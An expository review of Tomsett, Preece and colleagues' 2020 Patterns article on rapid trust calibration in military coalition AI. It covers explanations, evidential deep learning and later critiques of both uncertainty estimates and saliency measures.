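# Tomsett, Preece and colleagues on rapid trust calibration through interpretable, uncertainty-aware AI

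## The paper and the coalition problem it addresses

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, by Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, is about how people can judge quickly, case by case, whether to rely on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It appeared on 10 July 2020 as a Perspective in *Patterns*, a data science journal from Cell Press. Tomsett and colleagues argue for a position and review other people's research, but report no experiment of their own. They consider a military coalition whose analysts take advice from AI software, and propose that the software should explain its outputs and report how uncertain they are.

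The eight authors are Richard Tomsett and Dave Braines of IBM's laboratory at Hursley in England; Supriyo Chakraborty of IBM in New York State; Alun Preece of Cardiff University; Federico Cerutti of Cardiff and the University of Brescia; Mani Srivastava of the University of California, Los Angeles; Gavin Pearson of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl); and Lance Kaplan of the US Army Research Laboratory. According to the journal's note on contributions, Tomsett conceived the article and wrote the first draft, and all eight reviewed and edited it. Preece, the second author, is Professor of Intelligent Systems at Cardiff. His staff profile, Cardiff University's *Professor Alun Preece*, also lists him as UK academic technical area lead of the research programme that produced the article.

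That programme was the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), which ran from 2016 to 2021. The two government laboratories worked with a group of universities and companies led by IBM. DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021) counts about 70 academic and research staff and about 36 doctoral students. The American and British governments split the programme's cost of $8 million a year equally, according to the U.S. Army's *Information science meeting brings together heavy-hitters in Army, academia and industry* (2018). So the sponsors had people among the authors, though the article carries the usual notice that its views are not official policy.

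### Four conditions of a coalition operation

A coalition in this sense is a group of allied forces, perhaps assembled in a hurry, that operates on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks at once. White, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *DAIS-ITA Scenario*, wrote the imagined operation that the alliance used as its backdrop. It moves in phases through countryside and city, with sensors and autonomous devices that the enemy can attack or disturb, over a radio spectrum that is both crowded and contested. Tomsett and colleagues pick out four conditions in this setting that cause trouble for AI:

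- Sensors may collect a great deal of data during a fast-moving operation, but nobody has the time or the staff to clean and label it, and retraining a model takes labelled examples.
- The situation can change dramatically, so that the data drift away from whatever they looked like at the start.
- Adversaries may manipulate data to confuse the AI and, through it, the people who make the decisions.
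- The network may be slow and unreliable, with no sure access to large central computers. AI services (stand-alone programs that each do one job, such as recognising objects in images) therefore run on low-power devices near the front and communicate directly with one another. Which of them an analyst can reach depends on the analyst's location, the state of the network and the tasks that have priority at that moment.

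Scarce labels, drift and manipulation all affect the data. A machine-learning model learns patterns from its training data, and nobody can guarantee how it will perform on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those data. Coalition partners will start an operation with models built on records of earlier ones. New terrain and changes in the enemy's behaviour then make the inputs less like those records, and there are too few labelled examples to update the models. More old data would not prevent the resulting errors. Manipulation fits this account less well than drift does, because a skilled deceiver may design an input to look ordinary, and the article does not treat that case separately.

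Because the network is weak, an analyst who trained on their own army's vehicle classifier may find that the only one they can reach belongs to a partner. The coalition formed too fast for joint training, and the available services change too often for anyone to get used to them. Changing conditions make this worse, because even an analyst who knows a system well knows only how it behaved on last month's data.

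### Trust, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues deliberately define trust narrowly. A person's *trust level* is how far they believe that an AI's outputs are correct or useful for what they are currently trying to do. A driver who follows a satnav without glancing at the road signs has a high trust level. *Trustworthiness* is how far the machine deserves that trust. The same satnav may deserve a great deal on a motorway and very little on a housing estate finished last month. *Trust calibration* means setting one's trust level to match the machine's trustworthiness. A driver who follows the satnav on the motorway but reads the street signs on the estate has calibrated their trust well.

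Calibration can fail in either direction. Users over-rely on a system when they accept wrong outputs, as when the driver turns into a road that closed in the spring. They under-rely on it when they reject correct outputs, as when the driver ignores an accurate warning of a traffic jam. Psychologists have studied a tendency behind each error. In automation bias, people let a computer's output replace their own thinking, and in algorithm aversion, they disregard algorithms that perform better than people. A design that only makes users more trusting therefore does not improve calibration, because it may reduce under-reliance but cause over-reliance.

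Tomsett, Preece and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from unpredictability in the event itself. A record of ten thousand tosses of a fair coin doesn't help anyone predict the next one. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. Someone who picks up a bent coin doesn't know how often it lands heads, but can find out by tossing it repeatedly. Before the first toss, the sensible forecast for either coin is fifty-fifty, so a single probability doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

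An image classifier should have high aleatoric uncertainty when a photograph shows a familiar kind of vehicle from an angle that hides the one feature distinguishing it from another familiar kind. If the vehicle is of a kind absent from the training data, epistemic uncertainty should be high. The second situation is typical in a new operation, which is why Tomsett and colleagues care most about epistemic uncertainty.

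### The error boundary, and why calibration has to be rapid

Tomsett and colleagues draw on *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) to explain how people normally learn when to rely on a machine. *Beyond Accuracy* studies the error boundary, which separates the inputs an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Formally, if a model h gives the output h(x) for an input x, the error boundary is a function f(x, h(x)) that is true where the output is correct and false where it is not. This differs from the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs the model puts in different classes.

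The user has only a mental model of what the system can and cannot do. Bansal and colleagues write the simplest version as m(x′), again true or false, where x′ stands for the features the person can see. These may differ from the features the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips their tablets when the electronic record doesn't show it. The person over-relies on the system when m is true and f is false, and under-relies on it when the reverse holds.

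Bansal and colleagues built a game to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Paid online workers, 25 in each condition, decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin made a recommendation for each object. The worker could accept it, which earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the correct answer and earned nothing. At those rates, accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than four times in five. The experimenters had generated the rule for defects at random, so the workers could not learn the task itself, only where Marvin failed.

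The workers did learn, over many rounds with feedback after each. One worker saw objects with only three visible features, and Marvin failed on every small circle. This worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to override him on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of the mistakes came before about round 45. Scores dropped when the rule behind Marvin's errors had two parts joined by "or", and they generally dropped as the objects gained features. In the hardest condition, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share of workers choosing correctly stayed close to half. These figures probably overstate how well workers learned, since the experimenters had dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam.

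An analyst using a partner's image classifier is worse off than Marvin's colleagues in every respect. The inputs are images, with far more than three features, and the errors follow no rule that anyone could state in a sentence. The correct answer may arrive late or never. Because the data are unlike the training data, even people who know the system can't predict where it will err. Early mistakes in the game cost the worker 16 cents each and taught them something, but in a real operation such mistakes are the harm the analyst is there to prevent.

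Tomsett and colleagues argue that when every decision carries high stakes, a person must be able to set their trust quickly and adjust it from case to case. They call this *rapid trust calibration*. In the summary for general readers that accompanies the journal version, they propose that long-term interaction "would not be necessary" with a system that explains itself and reports its uncertainty. This is a stronger claim than saying that these features help, and the Marvin experiments do not test it. They show only that learning by experience is slow.

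Bansal and colleagues drew a different practical lesson from their results. They advised developers to choose models whose errors are consistent and simple to describe, even if those models are slightly less accurate, so that users can learn the error boundary sooner. They were wary of explanations because some describe how a system works without disclosing when it will fail, and checking one can take as long as doing the task unaided. Their advice is attractive for a hospital that will use one model for years, but much less useful to a coalition, because developers can make a model's errors simple and consistent only on the kinds of data they have.

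### Two earlier lines of work

The article joins two strands of research from within the alliance, one of which concerns uncertainty. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018), by Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues including Preece, argues that a system should judge each new input by how much similar data it was trained on, and tell the user when there was little. Its example is a set of training data that forms two clusters of points. A new point inside either cluster is easy to classify. A point midway between them, with plenty of examples on both sides, should get a belief of about one half for each class and low uncertainty. A point far from all the data should get little belief in either class and high uncertainty.

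Kaplan and colleagues took the arithmetic for this from subjective logic, a method of reasoning with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Suppose there are K possible answers and N observations, of which n support a given answer. The belief in that answer is n/(N + K), and the uncertainty is K/(N + K). For a coin that nobody has tossed, N is 0, so the uncertainty is 1 and the forecast is fifty-fifty. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the forecast is still fifty-fifty, but the belief in each side is about 0.49 and the uncertainty is only about 0.02.

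They then worked through an invented case. A commander must send medical supplies through a divided city by one of three routes, using 100 days of records, and the uncertainty about each route starts at 0.02. In one version, a camera at the marketplace reports violence on a day when attendance at both factions' community centres is normal. Because the records hold almost no such days, the uncertainty about the route past the market rises to 0.48. In another, the camera's neural network cannot classify the scene. The commander's staff look at the footage and see people dancing in step, which was not in the network's training data. Local experts explain that the tribes dance this way before they attack a common enemy, so the commander sends a heavy escort. The probabilities are made up, and the case illustrates the idea without testing it.

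The other strand concerns explanation. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019), which Preece and Cerutti wrote with Braines and with Tien Pham of the Army Research Laboratory, considers decision makers who have no technical training and use "relatively unfamiliar" sensors and software. They need interpretability, meaning that a person can understand the reasons for an AI system's output. An explanation is the information the system gives about why it produced a particular output. Preece and Cerutti wanted explanations in layers so that different people could take what they needed. The layers are a trace back to the model's internal states, a justification that links input to output, and an assurance that refers to policy and to the alternatives considered.

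An early list of the coalition's difficulties also appears here: rapid change, little real training data, noisy inputs and deceptive adversaries. The *Patterns* article adds the weak network and its shifting set of services. Preece and Cerutti noted that such difficulties are common in government and public-sector work, so the problem is not only a military one. They also reused the marketplace dance, but in their version it is a harmless local custom, and a recording of rhythmic chanting helps to identify it as one. In the other paper, the same movements on camera mean an attack, and telling the two apart requires knowledge of the place.

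Earlier work had already begun to combine interpretability with uncertainty awareness. Kaplan and colleagues wanted the system to explain where its uncertainty came from, and Preece and Cerutti included measures of uncertainty in their assurance layer. Tomsett and colleagues were the first of these groups to focus on trust calibration, and they asked for it in a particularly difficult case, where the analyst has had no time to get to know the system.

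## The case for giving explanations and uncertainty together

Tomsett and colleagues treat rapid trust calibration as a communication problem in which the system has to convey its strengths and weaknesses along with each output. The literature on decision-making suggests that the analyst needs to know what the system can do and how reliable its current output is. Explanations are meant to help the analyst understand what the system can do, and uncertainty estimates are meant to indicate how reliable the output is.

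The argument for explanations starts from a gap between what developers train a model to do and what its users want to know. Suppose a neural network sorts photographs of enemy vehicles into types, and an analyst uses it to judge how great a threat a force poses. The threat depends on what the vehicles can do, but the network has learned only which visual features go with which label. It will tend to confuse types that look alike, even if they differ greatly in capability. An explanation that marks the features behind an output lets the analyst notice that the network classifies vehicles by appearance rather than by threat. Chance patterns in old training photographs can widen the gap, possibly without anyone noticing them before deployment.

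The main argument for providing both explanations and uncertainty is that each can reveal a problem the other misses. An explanation describes what the model has learned but doesn't directly show what the training data left out, which epistemic uncertainty is supposed to indicate. If a model has learned the wrong pattern from plenty of relevant data, its epistemic uncertainty will be low, but its explanation will look odd to an expert. A model with no relevant data may still produce a sensible-looking explanation, and then only the uncertainty gives a warning.

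### The four vehicles

Tomsett and colleagues illustrate the argument with four inputs to a classifier that distinguishes two types of enemy vehicle. Inputs A and B, one of each type, resemble many training images and lie far from the decision boundary, so the classifier should classify them with low epistemic uncertainty.

Input C confuses the classifier, which has learned to use camouflage to tell the types apart. The explanation shows the analyst that the classifier has concentrated on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows, as the developers may not have, that the enemy paints several patterns on both types, and so infers that the output may be wrong.

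Input D shows a camouflage pattern that the enemy has only just introduced. Nothing like it appeared in the training data, so the classifier should report high epistemic uncertainty, and the analyst should disregard its answer. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst. The classifier represents each image as a point in an internal space of learned features. For an image this unfamiliar, that point has no settled meaning, so an explanation of why the classifier put it there may be meaningless too.

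Tomsett and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived and overly simplified", and it works for C only if the analyst already knows that camouflage does not identify the vehicle. Someone who joined the operation last week might find the highlighted pattern reassuring. Even an expert learns only that the classifier had a bad reason, and its answer may still be right. A classifier that sorts by camouflage presumably does so for A and B as well, and it gets those right. An analyst who rejected every output with a highlighted pattern would under-rely on the classifier.

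D is also a convenient case, because the novelty is in the feature the classifier uses. If the enemy instead fielded a new type of vehicle in an old camouflage pattern, a classifier that relies mainly on camouflage could treat it as familiar and report low uncertainty. The analyst would then have to catch the error from the explanation. This is another reason to provide both cues, but it also means that the uncertainty estimate can miss novelty in features the classifier barely uses.

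The same reasoning applies to medicine. A radiologist could use explanations to check whether a diagnostic system agrees with their own expertise, and epistemic uncertainty to notice when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

### Who says what, in what form, to whom

Tomsett and colleagues organise the problem using Harold Lasswell's 1948 model of communication, which covers who says what, in what form, to whom and with what effect. Richard Braddock later added the circumstances and the purpose. In the coalition case, the speaker is the AI system, the listener is the decision maker, and the purpose is to improve that person's decisions. The two-part argument establishes what the system should communicate. It does not specify the form, which might be a number, a word or a coloured map, or the circumstances, which range from a quiet headquarters to a post under fire.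 The effect depends on all of these and on the listener's characteristics.

The model is a checklist and does not predict which form will work. It is useful for stopping researchers from generalising too freely, since a result about trained analysts with time to spare may not hold for a hurried commander. The advice for developers is to work with each class of user to write down what explanations they need and how the system should communicate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to them. Experiments must then test whether people make good use of the information, but this first requires explanations and uncertainty estimates that deserve attention.

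### Evidential deep learning

One candidate for the uncertainty estimate came from researchers connected to the alliance. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) replaced softmax, the function at the end of most neural network classifiers. Softmax converts the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. It compares the classes only with one another, so it discards any sign that none of them fits. Sensoy and colleagues instead used a function whose outputs cannot be negative, and interpreted each output as the amount of evidence for a class.

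With K classes and evidence e_k for class k, the method sets α_k = e_k + 1. These α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. Their sum is S. The expected probability of class k is α_k/S, and the uncertainty is K/S. The arithmetic is that of subjective logic, as in the coin example earlier, except that the evidence is now something the network estimates from an image and no longer a count of observations. Here are four cases with three classes:

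| Evidence | S | Uncertainty | Highest probability | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (27, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.10 | 0.93 | Clear example of a known class |
| (14, 13, 0) | 30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Conflict between two known classes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Hardly any evidence |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | No evidence at all |

The two middle rows have the same highest probability and differ only in their uncertainty. In the conflict case, a better camera angle might resolve the uncertainty. In the other, the classifier has not learned enough to classify the input reliably.

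The network learns in training how much evidence to assign to each class. The training procedure penalises the squared error of each class's expected probability p, plus a variance term p(1 − p)/(S + 1), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. A further penalty pushes evidence for incorrect classes towards zero, and its weight grows over the first ten passes through the data. The procedure is meant to make the network default to "I do not know" when it cannot classify an image correctly. But training includes no unfamiliar images, so the network is never directly taught to assign them little evidence, and whether it does so has to be tested.

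Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir trained an evidential network and other networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on letters. They also trained them on five categories of small photographs (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) and tested them on five others, including cars and cats. In both tests the evidential network spread its probabilities much more evenly over the available answers than the other networks did, as it should when none of the answers is right. It was nearly as accurate on the five familiar photograph categories, at 83% against 84% for the best alternatives. When the researchers gradually rotated an image of the digit 1, a standard network classified it with high confidence as a 2 and then a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

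The main alternatives to evidential networks in 2020 were Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes. A Bayesian network represents epistemic uncertainty as a spread of plausible values for its weights, and usually has to process each input many times with different sampled weights, which is a burden for a low-power device near the front. A Gaussian process represents uncertainty about the function from inputs to outputs and can compute it exactly, but it works poorly on high-dimensional data such as images. An evidential network needs only one pass, and software can use its output directly in subjective logic to combine it with reports from sources of differing reliability.

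Letters among digits are much easier to detect as novel than fresh paint on a known vehicle. *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the DAIS alliance's summary for defence readers, acknowledges that the initial methods were tested on "simulated and academic data sets" and calls for relevant military ones. It also says the method lets decision makers rely on a system only when it is reliable, a stronger claim than such tests can support.

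A follow-up, *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), again used handwritten digits and small photographs, but assigned a cost to each kind of mistake. On the photographs, the average cost was 11.39 for a standard network, 10.37 for a plain evidential network, and 2.58 for an evidential network that also learned the costs and favoured the safer answer when its evidence was weak. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit came from using the uncertainty estimate to choose safer answers. Such an estimate is of little use until a system or a person acts on it.

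### Whether the explanations are faithful

Tomsett and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which urges people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use inherently interpretable models instead. Such a model might be a short list of rules that a person can follow from start to finish. An explanation added afterwards to a neural network simplifies a complicated process, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where.

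Tomsett and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that many after-the-fact explanations are hard to validate and that some fail basic checks, which would rule out neural networks for high-stakes support. They reply that coalitions need to interpret images, audio, video and sensor streams, and that neural networks learn useful features of these data that people struggle to specify by hand. They put their hope in networks with interpretability built in, and cite several examples, including one Rudin co-wrote. Their reply shows that neural networks are useful for these data, but not that the explanations available in 2020 were safe to rely on, and to that extent Rudin's objection stands.

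Some of the evidence for her view came from Tomsett and Preece themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. A map has high fidelity if it matches what the classifier does. Researchers usually measure fidelity by altering pixels in order of their supposed importance and watching how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The study applied such measures to one network, using four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network.

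The measures disagreed badly. The ranking of the methods changed when the experimenters replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, and roughly reversed when they altered the least important pixels first, with the edge detector ranked best. The measures were also inconsistent from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means random rankings, the highest value in the study was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

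Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues present this as an illustration from a single model, and they tested the measures of fidelity, not the maps directly. A given map may be accurate, but nobody can vouch for it to an analyst. Input C is an awkward case because camouflage is full of edges. A map that behaved like an edge detector would highlight the pattern whether or not the classifier had used it, and the analyst would draw the same conclusion either way.

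More recent work links explanations to uncertainty. Many methods explain an output by hiding or blurring parts of the input and recording how the model's probabilities change. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) point out that the altered inputs are unlike the training data, so the probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that outputs given with 90% confidence, for example, are not right 90% of the time. They prove that this error directly reduces how much a set of features appears to contribute to the model's performance. Tomsett and colleagues warned that explanations could be meaningless for an unfamiliar input such as D. If Decker and colleagues are right, the explanation of a familiar vehicle can also be wrong, because the method creates unfamiliar versions of it. Their solution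 adjusts the model's confidence according to how much of the input has been altered, without changing its predictions. In their tests on tabular data and photographs, it made explanations more stable and better at identifying the features that mattered.

### Whether the estimates measure epistemic uncertainty

By definition, epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model sees more data, but the uncertainty that evidential networks report appears not to. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analysed a wide family of these methods and found that training drives the network towards a target that does not depend on the number of examples. In the simplest variants, S for a familiar input tends towards K + 1/λ, where the developer chooses λ. With three classes, a λ of 0.1 gives an uncertainty of 3/13, or about 0.23,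 and a λ of 0.01 gives about 0.03, however much data there is. In the coin example, by contrast, the uncertainty fell to 0.02 because there had been a hundred tosses. The original 2018 method has a more complicated target, but the same argument applies. In experiments, the reported uncertainty stayed almost flat as the training set grew, even while accuracy improved.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that these measures are relative. An evidential network may correctly rank D as more uncertain than A, but the value it gives D has no fixed meaning. This matters in a coalition because partners may train their classifiers with different settings. An uncertainty of 0.3 could then be routine from one classifier and a serious warning from another, and an analyst who had just switched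 between them would have no way of knowing which it was.

How much of the case for uncertainty still holds depends on what the analyst needs. Shen and colleagues think evidential networks are best understood as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and can be useful as such. A detector is enough for Input D. The invented route-planning case from 2018 requires more, because the commander's software combines the numbers with other evidence. Shen and colleagues suggest training many models on random subsets of the data, then teaching a single network to reproduce their disagreement. This adds computation mainly during training, so the finished network could still run on a small device, though retraining it during an operation would be harder.

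Other methods have a related weakness. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that Bayesian, ensemble and evidential estimates all leave out bias, the error that a model would make on average over many training runs. They trained an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement serves as the estimate, on data with a difficult curve and almost no noise at one end. The networks all smoothed the curve in the same way, so epistemic uncertainty looked low, and the method counted their shared error as noise in the data. Vehicle classifiers that had all learned to rely on camouflage could similarly agree about input C.

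Jiménez and colleagues conclude that users in high-stakes settings can rely on such estimates only if developers acknowledge the limitations and users fully understand them. An analyst who has just started using the system can hardly understand them that well.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, reports a general view that evidential methods are unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty, but is more hopeful about other methods. Hoarau proposes that when a group of models reports a given spread, their squared error around the true frequency should, on average, equal that spread. On small photographs, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well on this test. A Bayesian version of a simple linear classifier came close to perfect on artificial data that suited it but did poorly on the photographs. The quality of an estimate therefore depends on how well the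 model suits the problem, and checking it requires labelled examples from that problem, which a coalition lacks at the start of an operation.

Adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, are harder still to handle. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir reported in 2018 that their network stayed suitably uncertain about them, but Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, find that evidential networks are particularly vulnerable to them and make overconfident mistakes. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes an attack in which a stronger penalty on incorrect evidence made the network more uncertain about the altered images, as it should be. It also reports that adversarial training, a defence that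 adds altered images to the training data, was sensitive to that penalty and could become ineffective.

Barker and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. It makes several harmless variations of each input, checks whether the network treats them consistently, and raises the uncertainty if it does not. In their experiments, the system accepted up to about 90% fewer adversarial inputs and up to about 55% fewer out-of-distribution inputs. These are best-case results on research data sets, and a capable enemy would try to design images that also pass the consistency check. Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues list robustness to adversarial attacks among the further requirements that real-world classifiers might have to meet.

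## How the paper was used and which views oppose it

DAIS ITA ended in 2021, before most of these doubts about uncertainty estimates were published. Its final report lists rapid trust as one of 65 entries under "Key Achievements", in a group on trusted AI that also includes the work on uncertainty awareness and on the unreliable measures of saliency maps.

### The alliance's account of the work

The programme also published the entry separately, as DAIS ITA's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It goes beyond the *Patterns* article to include earlier work on six roles people can have in relation to an AI system, and a study of the explanations users prefer. According to the entry, the research supplies "high level design requirements" and a framework for designing, building and testing military AI.

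The entry also states that these techniques "will allow" users to quickly form a good enough mental model and know when not to trust an output. The article only proposed this, and the entry has no measurements to support the stronger wording. The next entry in the report, on recognising patterns of activity, includes trial results in which training was three to four times faster and needed up to 100 times less labelled data. Unlike the rapid trust entry, it also has a technology readiness level, which rates how close an invention is to practical use.

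In its account of its own work, the DAIS ITA programme records a presentation at AI Fest 3, a UK defence event, and says the AI research community "embraced" the concepts, without naming anyone who did. Independent experts assessed the alliance every year, and a joint American and British panel praised it for keeping academics on military problems while they did basic research. The alliance also won a team award from the two governments' science and technology review in June 2021. But the panel's remarks and the award concern the whole programme, not rapid trust calibration specifically. A cybersecurity laboratory at Cerutti's university in Brescia has since presented the paper as relevant to judging security alerts, but Cerutti is a co-author, so this is not an independent assessment either.

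### Systems that people can tell things

In the article's proposal, information passes only from the machine to the person, but Tomsett and colleagues ultimately want it to pass both ways. They call a system *tellable* if people can give it new knowledge directly, in terms they understand. An analyst who knows that both types of vehicle carry the same camouflage could then correct the classifier as well as discount its answer. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that such a system might also estimate what its user knows and adapt how it communicates to account for the user's biases. Building a tellable system is difficult because a neural network's internal representations don't come in words or concepts that people use. They hope to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit concepts and rules, but say that how to do this is an open problem.

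*Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) describes a first attempt. Six of its seven authors also wrote the *Patterns* article. Their software, Cogni-Sketch, displays a diagram of linked concepts that both people and programs can extend. In one example, a user connects a nightclub camera to a network that recognises human activities. The network learned from general video clips and often reports shot put and hammer throwing. The user has no time to retrain it, so they mark those two labels as normal for this camera, and later stages of the system ignore them. In another example, the user defines a bomb attack as a combination of sounds, such as an explosion and a siren, within limits of time and place. The software turns this definition into logical rules that other programs can apply immediately.

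This gets round the shortage of labelled data, but the network has still learned nothing about nightclubs. If it also labelled a fight as hammer throwing, the system would presumably now discard the fight. In these examples a system designer does the telling, and the analyst who later relies on the system may not know which labels the designer switched off. Braines and colleagues want users to spot the system's flaws and notice when its output is uncertain, but they also expect explanations to raise people's confidence in it, which is not the same as calibrating their trust.

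The second piece of software is the Situational Understanding Explorer, which Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues built to try out such ideas (*An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding*, 2020). It shows a city map with each partner's sensors and the events they detect. A red marker means a strong belief that something significant is happening, amber a medium one and yellow a weak one. When the system reports a shooting, the user can open the video and see that the gunman is highlighted and a passer-by is not. The platform's requirements include showing both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the colours show only how strong the belief is, so the user can't tell from a yellow marker which kind of uncertainty made it weak.

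The platform served as the front end for two demonstrations with audio and video from live exercises, which showed that the components worked together. To test whether the components helped anyone, Barrett-Powell and colleagues planned experiments on layered explanations, and Braines and colleagues planned simple tasks for online workers and a smaller exercise for specialists such as intelligence analysts.

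### Citations, and one that claims too much

Tomsett and colleagues' paper had 76 citations in Scopus, an index of scholarly publications, on 6 December 2025, according to Cardiff University's repository. A page on the UPDF website listed 140 citations in June 2026 without naming the index. Indexes cover different publications, so the gap probably doesn't mean that citations nearly doubled in six months.

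Within the alliance, Barrett-Powell and colleagues cite the article for the idea that an operator can calibrate their trust in a partner's software, and for the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Outside the alliance, Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, cites it in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (2023). He suggests that a decision aid could use uncertainty estimates to choose which options to show, and cites the *Patterns* article to support his statement that such estimates "are known to help decision making".

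Miller presents a proposal by Tomsett and colleagues as a finding. They wrote that giving uncertainty estimates along with explanations may improve trust calibration, "but research remains to be done in this area." They cited a survey that had found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions. They knew of studies in which particular non-numerical displays of uncertainty or confidence improved calibration, but only in specific settings. A reader who knew the article only through Miller would think the main question was settled.

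### Evidence for and against the analyst's own hypothesis

Miller cites the article with approval, but he objects to the kind of system it describes, which gives an answer and then explains it. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you propose to do and gives you evidence for and against it. At a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. Their preference is weak evidence about which friend leads to better decisions, especially since Miller also cites an experiment in which participants least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

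Miller's main argument is that people who receive a recommendation tend to fixate on it, looking for reasons to accept it and neglecting the alternatives. Explanations seldom correct this because they usually set out the case for the recommendation. Miller cites experiments in which most participants hardly engaged with explanations, and others in which explanations increased over-reliance. He also describes a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

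Miller therefore wants tools that behave like Prudence, and calls the approach *evaluative AI*. His example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions without choosing among them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can ask about it and learn that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor decides which condition to examine next.

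Miller doesn't discuss military coalitions, so what follows about them is inference. An analyst who suspected that a vehicle was of the second type could ask the classifier for evidence on both sides. But if the classifier had learned to identify vehicles by their camouflage, its evidence would be mostly about camouflage and as misleading as its answer. The analyst would still need a warning about unfamiliar inputs. Miller's research agenda includes measures of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so he disagrees much more with Tomsett and colleagues about explanations than about uncertainty.

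Time is the more obvious difficulty, because Miller reserves evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. He accepts that Bluster can be useful when time is short. An analyst classifying one vehicle after another under fire faces high stakes without time to explore, while a staff officer at headquarters judging whether the enemy is preparing an attack may have that time. Exploring options does not always slow people down. Miller cites a 2013 study by Pfaff and colleagues in which visual tools for comparing options made decisions faster and more accurate.

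He concedes that his approach demands more mental effort, which people prefer to avoid, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He hopes they will pay more attention to a tool that follows their own line of thought and leaves them in control. He also notes that the experiments on inattention used members of the public with little at stake. Trained analysts may be more attentive, but that would also weaken the case against giving them explained recommendations.

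### Testing the black box

Max Shen (2022), who worked at the biotechnology company Genentech and is not the Shen of the evidential deep learning study, raises a more radical objection in *Trust in AI*. He disputes the widespread belief that people can't trust a model without seeing inside it. He argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people need only be able to run the model at will. Doctors, for example, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker but gradually learn to rely on it.

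Shen begins by defining what a person trusts the model to do. A *trust contract* specifies the data the model will meet, the tasks it must perform on them and a test of success. The model's trustworthiness is then a conditional probability:

P(the model succeeds on the contract | B)

Here B is the available evidence about the model's behaviour. Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion drawn from it, a *behaviour certificate*. Shen argues that anyone who can run the model on any data and any task can collect the evidence they need without looking inside. For complex systems, inspection alone is not enough, just as programmers test their code as well as reading it, and doctors want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work. The paper's title says without qualification that running the model is necessary, but the body limits this claim to "many real problems"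 and allows that inspection may be enough when both model and contract are simple.

A pacemaker patient can learn gradually, but Tomsett and colleagues had already argued that a coalition analyst has no time to do so. The analyst may also lack the access Shen requires, because a weak network could limit how often they can query a partner's classifier.

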